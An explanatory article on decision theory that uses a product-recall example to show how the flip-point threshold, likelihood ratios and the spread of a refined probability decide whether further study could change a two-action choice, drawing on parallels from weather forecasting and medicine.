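# The value of refining a two-state probability before choosing between two actions

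## What is being decided, and what does refining the probability mean?

In decision theory, the value of refining a probability is the expected gain from improving an estimate of how likely something is before acting on it. The simplest case has two actions and two possible states of the world, and which action is better depends on which state holds. A chooser who does not know the state can act on their current probability, or first do more work, such as a study, a test or an afternoon of hard thinking, and act on the resulting probability. That work takes time or money, so it helps to know roughly what it is worth before starting.

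The problem is a small part of the theory of the value of information. In the theory's best-known proof, I. J. Good showed in 1967 that a consistent chooser does not do worse, on average, by taking free evidence into account. Frank Ramsey had already reached this result in a note he never published, and Janina Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931, as Torsell (2024) describes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

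### A batch to recall or ship

A firm has a batch of product that may be contaminated. It can recall the batch, which costs 40 whether or not the batch is contaminated, or ship it, which costs 100 if it is contaminated and nothing if it is clean. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. The firm puts the probability of contamination at 0.50.

| | Contaminated | Clean | Average, at a probability of 0.50 |
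|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Ship | −100 | 0 | −50 |

The two middle columns are the states, the rows are the actions, and the entries are payoffs, which are all negative or zero because the firm is choosing only among costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the same kind of table, about whether to take an umbrella on a stroll, to explain Leonard Savage's 1954 theory. For Savage, a state is a feature of the world that the chooser is unsure about and cannot control. Here, the batch is either contaminated or clean, and nobody at the firm knows which.

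The probability matters only because neither row is better in both columns. If a recall cost 120, shipping would be cheaper even with a contaminated batch, and the firm could ship without considering the probability.

The 0.50 describes what the firm knows about the batch, not how much of it is contaminated. Philosophers call a number like this a degree of belief, or a credence. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who is 50-50 on whether they left the gas on. Two inspectors with different evidence can give the same batch different probabilities without either being mistaken. The other common reading takes a probability to be a long-run frequency, the share of cases in which something happens. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* notes that the belief reading has the advantage of also covering cases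 with no frequency to draw on. The firm may never have had a batch quite like this one, but it still has to decide what to do with it.

For each action, the firm multiplies the payoff in each state by the probability of that state and adds the results to get the expected payoff. A recall costs 40 in either state, so its expected cost is 40. Shipping has an expected cost of 0.50 × 100 + 0.50 × 0 = 50. The firm therefore recalls, which lowers its expected cost by 10.

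Shipping this batch will cost either 100 or nothing, so the 50 is not a forecast. There is an even chance that the firm will spend 40 recalling a good batch. That would not mean the firm had reasoned badly, but the prospect is annoying, which is why someone in the meeting will say they should find out more first.

### The state, the rate and the estimate

"Find out more" could mean several things.

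If the firm opens the batch and runs a test that never errs, it learns the state, and the probability becomes 1 or 0. Ronald Howard compared this to hiring a perfect clairvoyant in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He used the clairvoyant's fee as an upper limit on what any real investigation could be worth.

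The firm might instead learn the long-run rate at which the factory produces contaminated batches under the conditions in which it made this one. People often confuse this rate with the state of the batch. Suppose the engineers think the rate is 0.30, 0.35 or 0.85, each equally likely. The firm's probability of contamination is the average of the three, 0.50. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, calls such a rate definitive, meaning that the firm would adopt it as its probability if it knew it. Until then, he shows, consistency requires the firm to use the mean of the possible values rather than the median, which people sometimes suggest. Here the median is 0.35, so a firm that used it would estimate the cost of shipping at 35 and ship because that is less than the cost of a recall. But shipping would cost 50 on average, which is more than a recall.

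Knowing the rate exactly would not tell the firm whether its own batch is contaminated. Even at a rate of 0.85, 15 batches in every 100 are clean. But while the rate is uncertain, a result from one batch is evidence about another. If the firm tests another batch made under the same conditions and finds it contaminated, the rate of 0.85 becomes more credible, and the probability that the unopened batch is contaminated rises from 0.50 to about 0.62. A clean result would lower it to about 0.38. Howard illustrates this with a coin. Unless you are absolutely sure that it is fair, seeing a head should raise your probability of heads on the next toss. His main example is nuclear power, where the failure of one plant in a group can considerably raise the probability that another will fail.

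Finally, the firm might improve its estimate without observing this batch or any other. For example, someone might reread the cleaning logs, notice that the first guess ignored a change of supplier, or build a proper model of how contamination spreads along the line. The improved estimate may be of this batch's state, as when someone learns that a valve was left open on the day it was made, or of the rate across all batches, as when the valve turns out to be badly designed.

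Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, treat the value of refining a probability as something that can be calculated like any other value. In their example, a host can hold a party outdoors, which is worth 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain, or indoors, which is worth 0.57 in sunshine and 0.67 in rain. He is unsure what probability of rain he would settle on after careful thought, but the average of the values he might reach is 0.4. If he does no more thinking, he should use 0.4, which narrowly favours holding the party indoors, with an expected value of 0.61 against 0.60 outdoors. He could also consult his own knowledge more carefully and arrive at a different probability without observing the weather.

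Calculation also counts as refining the probability. In a 1968 paper in the same collection as Howard's, James Matheson observed that people usually decide how much analysis to do by intuition and budget. He proposed setting the amount by how much the analysis would improve the decision.

Refinement covers anything that may replace the present probability with a better informed one. The extreme case is a perfect test of the batch, which would remove the uncertainty. Usually the firm gets another probability and is still uncertain. Pettigrew mentions an inquiry that starts at 50% and can only end at 49% or 51%, a real but very small change in belief. Even good statistics can leave uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mountaineer who has comprehensive weather records for the region but must still judge how reliable they are and whether they apply to the day she means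 to climb.

Being better informed does not always mean being closer to the truth, either. In another of Pettigrew's examples, the weather is sunny, windy or rainy, with equal probability. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so you stay in. Then you learn, correctly, that it is not raining. The average for going out rises to 10, so you go out. It turns out to be windy, and you get 6 instead of 8. The evidence was true and you used it properly, but you would have been better off without it. Refinement can leave the firm worse off in the same way. Its value is an average over all the results the work might produce, including those that lead the firm to choose the worse action.

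### Why only the choice counts

The test on the other batch is valuable to the firm only because it might come back clean. If it comes back contaminated, the firm recalls its own batch, as it already planned to do. If it comes back clean, shipping costs a little under 38 on average, against 40 for a recall, so the firm ships instead.

This follows from how Pettigrew, drawing on Hosiasson, Ramsey and Good among others, defines the practical worth of a set of beliefs as the payoff of the option they lead you to pick. Suppose two firms face the same table, one with a probability of 0.50 and the other with 0.99. Both recall and pay 40, so the second firm gains nothing from being far more certain about its batch.

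Measures of information based only on probabilities ignore how much the outcomes matter. In a 1966 paper, Howard criticized attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures information by how improbable a message is, to decisions. Suppose you are as likely to lose all your money on the stock market as to have whale steak for supper. By Shannon's measure, news of either event carries the same amount of information, but most people would pay more for advance warning of the loss. Information that removes more uncertainty is also not necessarily worth more, though people commonly assume it is. *Information Systems in Management Science* credits Andrew Vazsonyi with a worked counterexample.

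*When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* argues that describing how unsure risk analysts are about their own probabilities is worth nothing when the final action has to rest on what people know now. Official guidance often urges analysts to provide such descriptions, on the grounds that they help people decide. In the recall problem, if the lorries leave within the hour, the firm orders the recall at the same expected cost whether its 0.50 is well established or is the average of three possible rates, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.85. The three rates matter only if there is time to learn something about them and still change the plan.

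The firm counts only the payoffs in its table, which do not include accuracy. People can reasonably value knowledge for other reasons, such as curiosity or because knowing would help them sleep. Pettigrew gives a separate account of evidence as a way to more accurate beliefs, whatever one does with them.

### What the simple version assumes

The payoffs are in units whose average the chooser wants to maximize. A big firm can use money for sums of this size, because losing 100 is about as bad for it as losing 50 twice. A firm that would close if it lost 100 would need to fill the table with utilities instead, which are numbers scaled to how good or bad each outcome is for the firm.

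Ranking the outcomes is not enough to choose between the actions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains for expected utility in general. Suppose a contaminated shipment cost 60 instead of 100. The firm would still rank a clean shipment first, a recall next and a contaminated shipment last, but shipping would cost 30 on average, and the firm ought to ship. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that when attitudes to risk matter, some writers measure the value of information by the rise in expected utility and others by the most that the chooser should pay for it. The two measures are equivalent for a firm that simply wants the most money on average.

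The choice of action also does not affect the state, so neither shipping the batch nor recalling it changes whether it is contaminated. Savage's theory makes this assumption, and Pettigrew describes rival theories that drop it. The assumption would fail if the batch spent three days in warm lorries and bacteria grew there. Shipping would then raise the probability of contamination, and the firm could no longer use one probability for both rows of the table. Refining the probability must not affect the state either, so an inspection that breaks the seals and lets contaminants in does not count as refinement.

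The firm decides only once whether to ship the batch. It cannot recall the batch after shipping it, and nothing it learns about this batch helps with the next.

The assumption that only two actions are available may be the least realistic one, because a real firm would soon think of shipping half the batch or holding all of it for a week. Poh and Horvitz treat the search for new options as a separate kind of refinement, with its own value. The party host in their example might remember the porch or rent a tent. He might also split "rain" into drizzle and downpour, or reconsider how much he would mind a wet party. Any of these could help him more than a better probability of rain. The recall problem excludes them all by keeping the actions, states and payoffs fixed and letting only the probability change.

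## At what probability does the better action change?

When the probability of contamination is 0.50, a recall saves the firm 10 on average. If the firm thought contamination was very unlikely, it would ship. The two actions are equally good at some probability in between, which depends only on the payoffs.

Acting means recalling the batch, and p is the present probability that the batch is contaminated. If it is contaminated, a recall costs 40 instead of 100, so acting gains B = 60. If it is clean, a recall costs 40 instead of nothing, so acting loses H = 40. B is 60 rather than the full 100 because the firm still pays for the recall when the batch is contaminated.

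Acting gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. Its expected advantage over not acting is therefore

pB − (1 − p)H = (B + H)p − H = (B + H)(p − t), where t = H/(B + H).

The firm should act when p is above t, where the advantage is positive, and not when p is below t. At exactly t, both choices are equally good. The value t is called the flip point, or threshold. For the firm it is 40/100 = 0.40, and the advantage of a recall is 100 × (p − 0.40), which is 10 at a probability of 0.50, as before. The factor in front, B + H, is the total stakes. Here it is 100, so each extra percentage point of probability makes a recall better by 1, or a thousand dollars.

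The same rule can be written in odds. The firm should act when the odds of contamination, p/(1 − p), exceed H/B, which here is 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. This form is useful to someone who can say how many times worse one mistake is than the other but cannot put a figure on either. If wrongly shipping were nine times as bad as wrongly recalling, the firm should recall once the odds passed 1 to 9, a probability of 0.10.

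Suppose the harm of shipping a contaminated batch doubles, to 200. B rises from 60 to 160, H stays at 40, and the flip point falls to 40/200 = 0.20. If the cost of a recall doubles instead, to 80, B falls to 20, H rises to 80, and the flip point rises to 0.80. At a probability of 0.50, the firm would recall in the first case and ship in the second. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the flip point at 0.40, although a mistake now costs ten times as much. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* makes a similar point about medical predictions: a doctor who knows the threshold can choose correctly without knowing the four payoffs behind it. Calculating how much a better probability is worth also requires knowing the total stakes.

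### The best payoff at each probability

On a graph of expected payoff against the probability of contamination, recalling is a flat line at −40. Shipping is a straight line that falls from 0 when the probability is 0 to −100 when it is 1. A firm that always picks the better action gets the expected payoff shown by the higher line at each probability.

| Probability of contamination | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
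|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Ship | 0 | −20 | −40 | −60 | −80 | −100 |
| Better of the two | 0 | −20 | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |

The bottom row traces two straight pieces that meet in a kink at 0.40. The slope is −100 to the left of the kink and 0 to the right, so it changes by 100, the total stakes. The change is always B + H because the gap between the two lines is the advantage of acting, which grows at the rate B + H.

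The graph is also convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. For example, the best payoffs at 0.20 and 0.60 are −20 and −40. Halfway between these points, at 0.40, the line joining them is at −30, while the graph is at −40. If both points are on the same side of the kink, the line runs along the graph.

Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, draws a different graph for medical students, counting only the costs of mistakes. In the recall problem, the expected cost would then be 60p for shipping and 40(1 − p) for recalling. Both lines now slope, but they still cross at p = 0.40. Within each state, counting only mistakes lowers the cost of both actions by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change.

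Sometimes the lines do not cross at any probability from 0 to 1. If a recall cost 120, B would be −20 and H would be 120, so the formula would put the flip point at 1.20, which is too high to be a probability. If instead an insurer paid the firm 50 for any recall, a recall would bring in 10 whether or not the batch was clean. B would be 110 and H would be −10, the formula would give −0.10, and the firm should recall even a batch it was sure was clean. Decision theorists say that one action dominates another when it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The graph of the best payoff is then a single straight line, and refining the probability cannot improve the choice.

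The signs of B and H need checking before anyone uses the formula. If both are negative, the formula still gives a number between 0 and 1, but the firm should act when the probability is below that number rather than above it. This happens when someone has swapped the labels of the two states.

### The same rule in weather forecasting and medicine

Meteorologists and doctors arrived at this rule separately. In the meteorologists' version, someone can pay a cost C to protect against bad weather or risk a loss L, and should protect when the probability of bad weather is greater than C/L. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, credits J. C. Thompson with the modern version, from 1950, and traces similar reasoning to two 1922 papers, by Anders Ångström and E. G. Bilham, which used forecasts without probabilities. Carter (1972),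 in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, gives Thompson and Glenn Brier's 1955 statement of the rule, which includes the case where the probability equals C/L and either action will do.

Protection costs C even when the weather is fine, so H = C. When the weather is bad, protection saves L but costs C, so B = L − C. The total stakes are L, and t = C/L. The recall problem has this form, with C = 40 and L = 100.

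The ratio varies widely between users. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists published estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. If each faces a 10% chance of harmful weather, the raisin grower should protect the crop, but the road crew should not grit. A forecaster who announces only "rain" or "no rain" cannot serve both. Carter points out that forecasting whichever is more likely amounts to assuming that everyone's ratio is 0.5. Wilks objects that such a forecaster in effect makes the decision for users without knowing their costs.

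Protection may also be only partial. Richardson extends the rule to four separate payoffs and again gets H/(B + H). If some of the contaminated product has already reached customers, recalling a contaminated batch might cost 70 in all. B then drops to 30 and the flip point rises to 40/70, or about 0.57, so the firm should ship at a probability of 0.50. Reluctance to risk a big loss lowers the flip point. Suppose a loss of 100 is scored at 0 and no loss at 1. A firm that cares only about average money scores a certain loss of 40 at 0.60, but a more cautious firm might score it at 0.70. The flip point is 1 minus this score, so the cautious firm recalls at any probability above 0.30.

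In medicine, the rule comes from a 1975 paper by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list the rule's assumptions in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*. The patient either has one particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor must decide whether to give it without being sure of the diagnosis. The treatment has the same downside for everyone, such as a risk of complications, but helps only patients who are ill.

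In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) define U1 as the utility of treating a patient who has the disease, U2 as that of treating one who does not, U3 as that of leaving a sick patient untreated, and U4 as that of leaving a healthy one untreated. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), which equals H/(B + H).

| | Recall | Weather | Medicine |
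|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Recall the batch | Protect | Treat |
| State | Contaminated | Bad weather | Disease |
| B | 60 | L − C | U1 − U3 |
| H | 40 | C | U4 − U2 |
| Flip point | 0.40 | C/L | 1/(1 + B/H) |

The medical form divides by H, so it works only if H is above zero. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* defends this condition by arguing that every real treatment does some harm. The threshold can fall almost anywhere, depending on how the treatment's harm compares with its benefit. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

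The threshold can also differ between patients with the same probability of the same disease. Edgell, McCabe and LaJoie, in *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making*, let it depend on how much the symptoms bother the patient. For a treatment that always cures the disease, their threshold is the patient's loss from undergoing treatment divided by the gain from a cure. Suppose the loss is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A patient who would gain 0.50 should be treated at any probability above 0.10, and one who would gain 0.10 should be treated only above 0.50. A patient who would gain only 0.04 is better off untreated at any probability.

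The 1975 rule requires that the payoffs do not change with the probability, and doctors can break this requirement without noticing. In their 2018 paper, Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a patient who has had a blood clot and may have another. If the doctor takes the next clot as the "disease" and also uses the risk of a clot to work out how bad it is to go untreated, the doctor counts the same risk twice. They suggest taking the patient's tendency to clot as certain and treating when the risk of another clot is above the harm of treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. If the drug causes bleeding as bad as a clot in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, treatment is better when the risk of another clot is above 2.5%. The firm would make the same mistake if it took the bad state to be "a customer falls ill" and also reduced the 100 to allow for the chance that nobody would.

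### Do doctors follow a threshold?

According to the same 2018 paper, few doctors use the model because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors actually apply. Doctors might still behave as if they had a threshold without calculating one. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) tested this in *How do physicians decide to treat*, using a web survey of 41 people, 39 of them practising physicians.

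Each doctor read six short cases and said whether they would treat the patient. Three cases concerned a possible pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs whose treatment can cause bleeding. The other three concerned the risk of relapse in acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. No further tests were available in any case. The cases gave figures for benefit and harm, and the instructions stated the probability above which the doctors should treat. The thresholds below follow from the ratios of benefit to harm in the study's design.

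| Case | Probability of disease or relapse | B/H | Threshold | Would treat, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, low bleeding risk | 50% | 10 | 9% | 41 |
| Embolism, base case | 50% | 3 | 25% | 40 |
| Embolism, high bleeding risk | 50% | 1 | 50% | 16 |
| Leukaemia, low relapse risk | 33% | 2 | 33% | 36 |
| Leukaemia, base case | 50% | 0.5 | 67% | 27 |
| Leukaemia, high relapse risk | 75% | 0.33 | 75% | 8 |

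For both diseases, fewer doctors chose treatment as the threshold rose. The embolism cases are clearer evidence of this, because the probability stayed at 50% and only the balance of benefit and harm changed. Almost all the doctors chose treatment in the first two embolism cases, so the results could not show a difference between those two.

Djulbegovic and colleagues then asked which of three thresholds best matched the individual decisions. The expected utility threshold used the benefits and harms from the medical literature. For the regret threshold, each doctor marked on two sliding scales how much they would regret failing to treat a patient who needed it and how much they would regret treating one who did not. The ratio of the two regrets replaced B/H. The third threshold came from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. It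 adjusted the expected utility threshold according to the doctor's regrets.

Of 246 decisions, expected utility matched 168, regret 187 and the dual-process model 208. After allowing for repeated answers from the same doctors, the dual-process model's odds of matching a decision were 2.61 times those of expected utility and 1.75 times those of regret. The paper swaps these two ratios, but its counts and confidence intervals fit the order given here. The odds for regret were 1.49 times those for expected utility, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

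The 2014 paper concludes that doctors depart from expected utility even after being told which choice maximizes it, and that bad arithmetic cannot be the reason. The study's scoring makes this hard to accept. In three of the six cases, the probability is exactly at the threshold, so treating and not treating have equal expected utility. The study counted only treating as matching expected utility in these cases, which produced 63 of the 78 decisions it scored as mismatches. In the leukaemia base case, a ratio of 0.5 puts the threshold at 67%, above the 50% chance of relapse, so not treating has the higher expected utility, yet the study counted the 27 doctors who treated as following expected utility.

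The other two models also had an advantage because they used each doctor's ratings of the same patient, given just before the decision. A doctor who had already decided to treat might well have reported more regret about not treating.

The paper says its sample is too small to settle which model is best in each case, and that other cases or wording might have produced different answers. It also lacks the most direct test of a threshold, since no two cases kept the benefits and harms fixed and changed only the probability.

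## When can a refined probability change the choice?

The firm recalls the batch at any probability above 0.40, so it would recall at the current estimate of 0.50. Further work can change that decision only by lowering the estimate by more than 0.10. Whether it could do so depends on how much evidence supports the 0.50, which may be a great deal or almost none.

### Two coins at 50%

*The Moral Value of Information* (Askell 2017) compares two coins. Nobody has tossed the first, and you know nothing about its bias. The second has landed heads in about half of a million tosses. You should give heads a probability of 50% on the next toss of either coin. But a few more tosses could easily change your estimate for the first coin and would make almost no difference for the second. Askell calls an estimate resilient if you expect it to stay stable as new evidence comes in.

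Suppose someone offers you a bet that pays 60 if the next toss is heads and costs you 40 if it is tails. These are the B and H of the recall problem, so the flip point is again 0.40, and you should take the bet on either coin. Now suppose you may toss the coin once before deciding. If you initially thought every bias of the untested coin was equally likely, a single tail lowers your probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3, and you should turn the bet down. With the tested coin, you would need to see about 250,000 tails in a row before turning it down.

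If you have to bet without tossing first, the difference between the coins doesn't matter, just as the engineers' three possible rates don't matter to a firm that must decide within the hour. Kyburg (1987), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, shows that for decisions in general, averaging the payoffs over all the probabilities that might be correct leads to the same choice as using the average probability, because each action's expected payoff is linear in the probability.

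The exception is a payoff that depends on more than one event, because, as Howard points out, the probability of several occurrences depends on more than the mean. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 with the tested coin but 1/3 with the untested one, since a first head is evidence that the untested coin favours heads. The untested coin is therefore the better choice for a bet that pays only on two heads, even if you can't toss it first.

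Ignoring uncertainty can also give the wrong mean. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. A statistical model puts his risk at 5.1% if the doctor treats the model's fitted coefficients as exact. The uncertainty in those coefficients matters here only because averaging over it lowers his mean risk to 4.7%, which means he should not have the biopsy.

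According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), many people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one of unknown bias, and some philosophers think this is reasonable. These philosophers replace the single probability with a set of probabilities, which for the coin of unknown bias might range from 0 to 1. Resilience captures the difference between the coins without such a set, but it does not justify preferring one bet to the other. People may also prefer the fair coin because they suspect anyone who offers them a bet of knowing something they don't. That can be a good reason to lower your probability of winning, but it hardly applies to the firm, since nobody is betting against it on the batch.

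### Deciding now and finding out more

Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, give the example of a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses to the station. Based on past journey times, the estimated chance of arriving on time is 70% with one bus and 67% with the other. The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.6), but the statistician should still take the bus with the 70% chance, because they can't suspend judgement and the only alternative is something like flipping a coin. Even a difference of half a percentage point would be enough reason to choose the bus with the higher chance.

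Vickers and colleagues say that the uncertainty should instead guide further research. For example, the statistician might record more journey times and use them on the next trip. They apply the same reasoning to a hypothetical model for deciding which men need a prostate biopsy. In a study of 600 patients, using the model at a risk threshold of 10% would spare a net 9 in every 100 men a biopsy, compared with doing a biopsy on everyone. Showing a statistically significant benefit would take a study four or five times as large. If doctors waited for that larger study, patients would meanwhile get the option that looks worse on the present evidence. They also warn that people have used calls for further research to delay curbs on tobacco and pollution.

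The same estimate can therefore justify waiting at one time and acting at another. Pearl (1987), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, quotes an example from David Spiegelhalter. A patient arrives at a specialist's clinic where 10% of patients have gastric cancer. The specialist may want to ask some questions before deciding anything. Afterwards, the probability may still be 10%, but it may be reasonable to examine the patient's stomach with an endoscope because more questions would hardly change the estimate.

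Pearl objects to this as an account of confidence. Suppose another patient refuses to answer questions. Questioning can't change the 10% for this patient either, but nobody would call the estimate better founded. Pearl is right about confidence, but his objection doesn't settle whether the specialist should wait. Waiting won't produce any answers, so the specialist should act on the 10%, even though it is shaky, unless another test is available.

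### Why nobody can expect the average to move

Suppose the firm can test its batch with an imperfect kit that flags 80% of contaminated batches and clears 80% of clean ones. The present probability of contamination is 0.50, so the two results are equally likely. The probability rises to 0.80 if the kit flags the batch and falls to 0.20 if the kit clears it. These are the two possible values of the refined probability, Q, and their average equals the present probability.

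Q always has mean p. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents this as a basic fact about consistent beliefs, and Kyburg supports it with an argument about bets. Suppose the firm put the probability at 0.50 today but expected its estimate next week to be 0.60 on average. Today it would be willing to sell, for 50, a ticket that pays 100 if the batch is contaminated. Next week it would be willing to buy the ticket back for 60 on average, for an expected loss of 10. If the firm expects the study to raise its estimate to 0.60 on average, it should move to 0.60 now.

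The firm can know which way a study will probably move its estimate, even though the mean of the possible new estimates equals the current one. Suppose the current estimate is 0.50, and a study has an 80% chance of raising it to 0.55 and a 20% chance of lowering it to 0.30. The estimate will probably rise, but the less likely fall is four times as large, so the mean is still 0.50.

Someone who knows the state can also predict which way the refined probability will move on average. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) gives the general result that evidence raises the probability of the truth on average. If the batch is contaminated, the kit will flag it 80% of the time, and the average refined probability of contamination is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68. If the batch is clean, the average is 0.32. The firm does not know which case it is in, so its expected refined probability is the average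 of 0.68 and 0.32, which is 0.50.

The spread, s, is the standard deviation of Q. For the kit it is 0.30, since either result moves the probability by that much. If p(1 − p) measures uncertainty about the state, the expected squared movement of the probability equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so the spread can be large only if the work is likely to remove much of the uncertainty. With the kit, uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, a drop of 0.09, which is 0.30 squared. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses this equality to test people's beliefs. If the squared movement of someone's estimates exceeds the fall in their uncertainty, on average, they are not updating consistently. A firm with records of its old estimates could check its analysts in the same way.

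### Which results cross the flip point

Refinement can change the choice only if Q could be on the other side of t from the current probability. If a study of the cleaning logs can only give a probability of 0.45 or 0.55, the firm will recall the batch either way. If the study can give 0.30 or 0.70, it can change the decision, because the firm will ship the batch at 0.30. Only a move towards t can change the choice, so the firm will still recall the batch at 0.70.

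The amount of uncertainty in an estimate is, by itself, little guide to whether refining it could change the choice. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* illustrates this with statins, which doctors typically consider once a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 10%. If a patient's risk could be anywhere from 30% to 95%, it is above the threshold wherever it falls in that range. A range of 5% to 30% is much narrower, but it leaves the decision in doubt because the risk could be on either side of the threshold.

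Pearl's article illustrates the same point with a coin from a disreputable gambler. You think there is an 80% chance that the coin is fair, a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance that it lands heads 40% of the time. If you would win 60 on heads and lose 40 on tails, investigating the coin can't give you a reason to refuse the bet, even though you have grounds for suspicion. Proof that the coin favors tails would only lower your probability of heads to 0.40, where taking the bet and refusing it are equally good. If the flip point were 0.45, the same proof would lead you to refuse the bet.

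In a large group of patients, some are likely to have risks close to almost any threshold. In *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022) used data on 1,000 patients to model the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack. Learning the correct risks would have had value except at thresholds above 85%, which no doctor would use. The firm has only one batch, and its probability could easily be too far from the threshold for a particular study to change the choice.

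The possible values of Q also depend on what work the firm does. If it could learn the factory's rate exactly, Q would be 0.30, 0.35 or 0.85. If it tested one other batch, Q would be about 0.38 or 0.62, and the lower figure is only just below the flip point. The firm needs to work out where a particular piece of work could move the estimate, which it can't tell from a general feeling that the 0.50 is unreliable.

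### How strong the evidence must be

The likelihood ratio of a test result is how many times more probable the result is for a contaminated batch than for a clean one. Multiplying the present odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. The firm starts at odds of 1 to 1 and is indifferent at odds of 2 to 3, so a result must have a likelihood ratio below 2/3 to reverse the recall. In general, the ratio needed to reach the flip point is H/B divided by the present odds.

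| Present probability | Present choice | Likelihood ratio that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Ship | Above 6 |
| 0.20 | Ship | Above 2.67 |
| 0.30 | Ship | Above 1.56 |
| 0.50 | Recall | Below 0.67 |
| 0.60 | Recall | Below 0.44 |
| 0.80 | Recall | Below 0.17 |
| 0.90 | Recall | Below 0.07 |

The kit flags 80% of contaminated batches (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of clean ones (its specificity). A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.20 = 4, and a clear result has one of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. A flag can switch the firm from shipping to recalling only if the current odds of contamination are above 1 to 6, a probability of about 0.14. A clear result can switch it from recalling to shipping only if the odds are below 8 to 3, a probability of about 0.73. If the probability is outside this range, neither result would change the firm's choice.

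A kit with 90% for both figures would widen the range to between 0.07 and 0.86, while one with 60% for both would narrow it to between 0.31 and 0.50. A clear result from the weaker kit would lower the firm's probability from its present 0.50 to exactly 0.40, which gives the firm no reason to change its plan.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for doctors, gives a medical example. More than 90% of men with typical angina, chest pain closely linked to exertion, have coronary artery disease. An exercise test is positive in about 70% of people with the disease and 15% of people without it. If the probability starts at 0.90, a positive result raises it to 0.98 and a negative one lowers it to 0.76. Most doctors would start treatment at probabilities well below 0.76, so they would treat these patients whatever the result.

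The same test can change the treatment decision for patients with less typical pain, about two-thirds of whom have the disease. A positive result raises their probability of disease to about 0.90, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.41. A doctor who treats only above 0.50 would therefore treat after a positive result but not after a negative one.

These calculations assume that a test works equally well whatever the probability of disease. The primer warns that this can be false, because a test may miss more cases at an early stage, when there are few symptoms and the probability is low. The calculated lower end of the useful range is then too low.

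Several pieces of evidence may together change the choice even if each is too weak to do so alone. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991) criticize computer systems that consider tests one at a time, because they may stop when no single test is worthwhile even though a group of tests would be. They add up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, so each result raises or lowers the total by a fixed amount.

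Suppose the firm has a very weak kit, with 55% sensitivity and 55% specificity. One result can only move the probability from 0.50 to 0.45 or 0.55. To reverse the recall, the natural log of the odds must fall by about 0.405, and each clear result lowers it by about 0.201. Two clear results lower it by about 0.401, which leaves the probability just above 0.40, so the firm still recalls. A third lowers the probability to about 0.35, and the firm ships. If the firm runs three tests, there is about a 13% chance that all three come back clear.

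The three results have to be independent once the state is fixed. If the kit keeps missing the same strain of bacteria, the second and third tests add little. According to the primer, medical researchers seldom check this assumption.

### The chance of a flip and the chance of a mistake

The chance that more work will change the decision can be lower or higher than the 50% chance that the recall is a mistake. People often give that 50% chance as the reason for doing more work.

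| Further work, starting from 0.50 | Possible values of Q | Chance of a flip | Chance of a mistake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of the cleaning logs | 0.45 or 0.55 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Kit with 80% sensitivity and specificity | 0.20 or 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Learning the factory's rate | 0.30, 0.35 or 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Perfect test of the batch | 0 or 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

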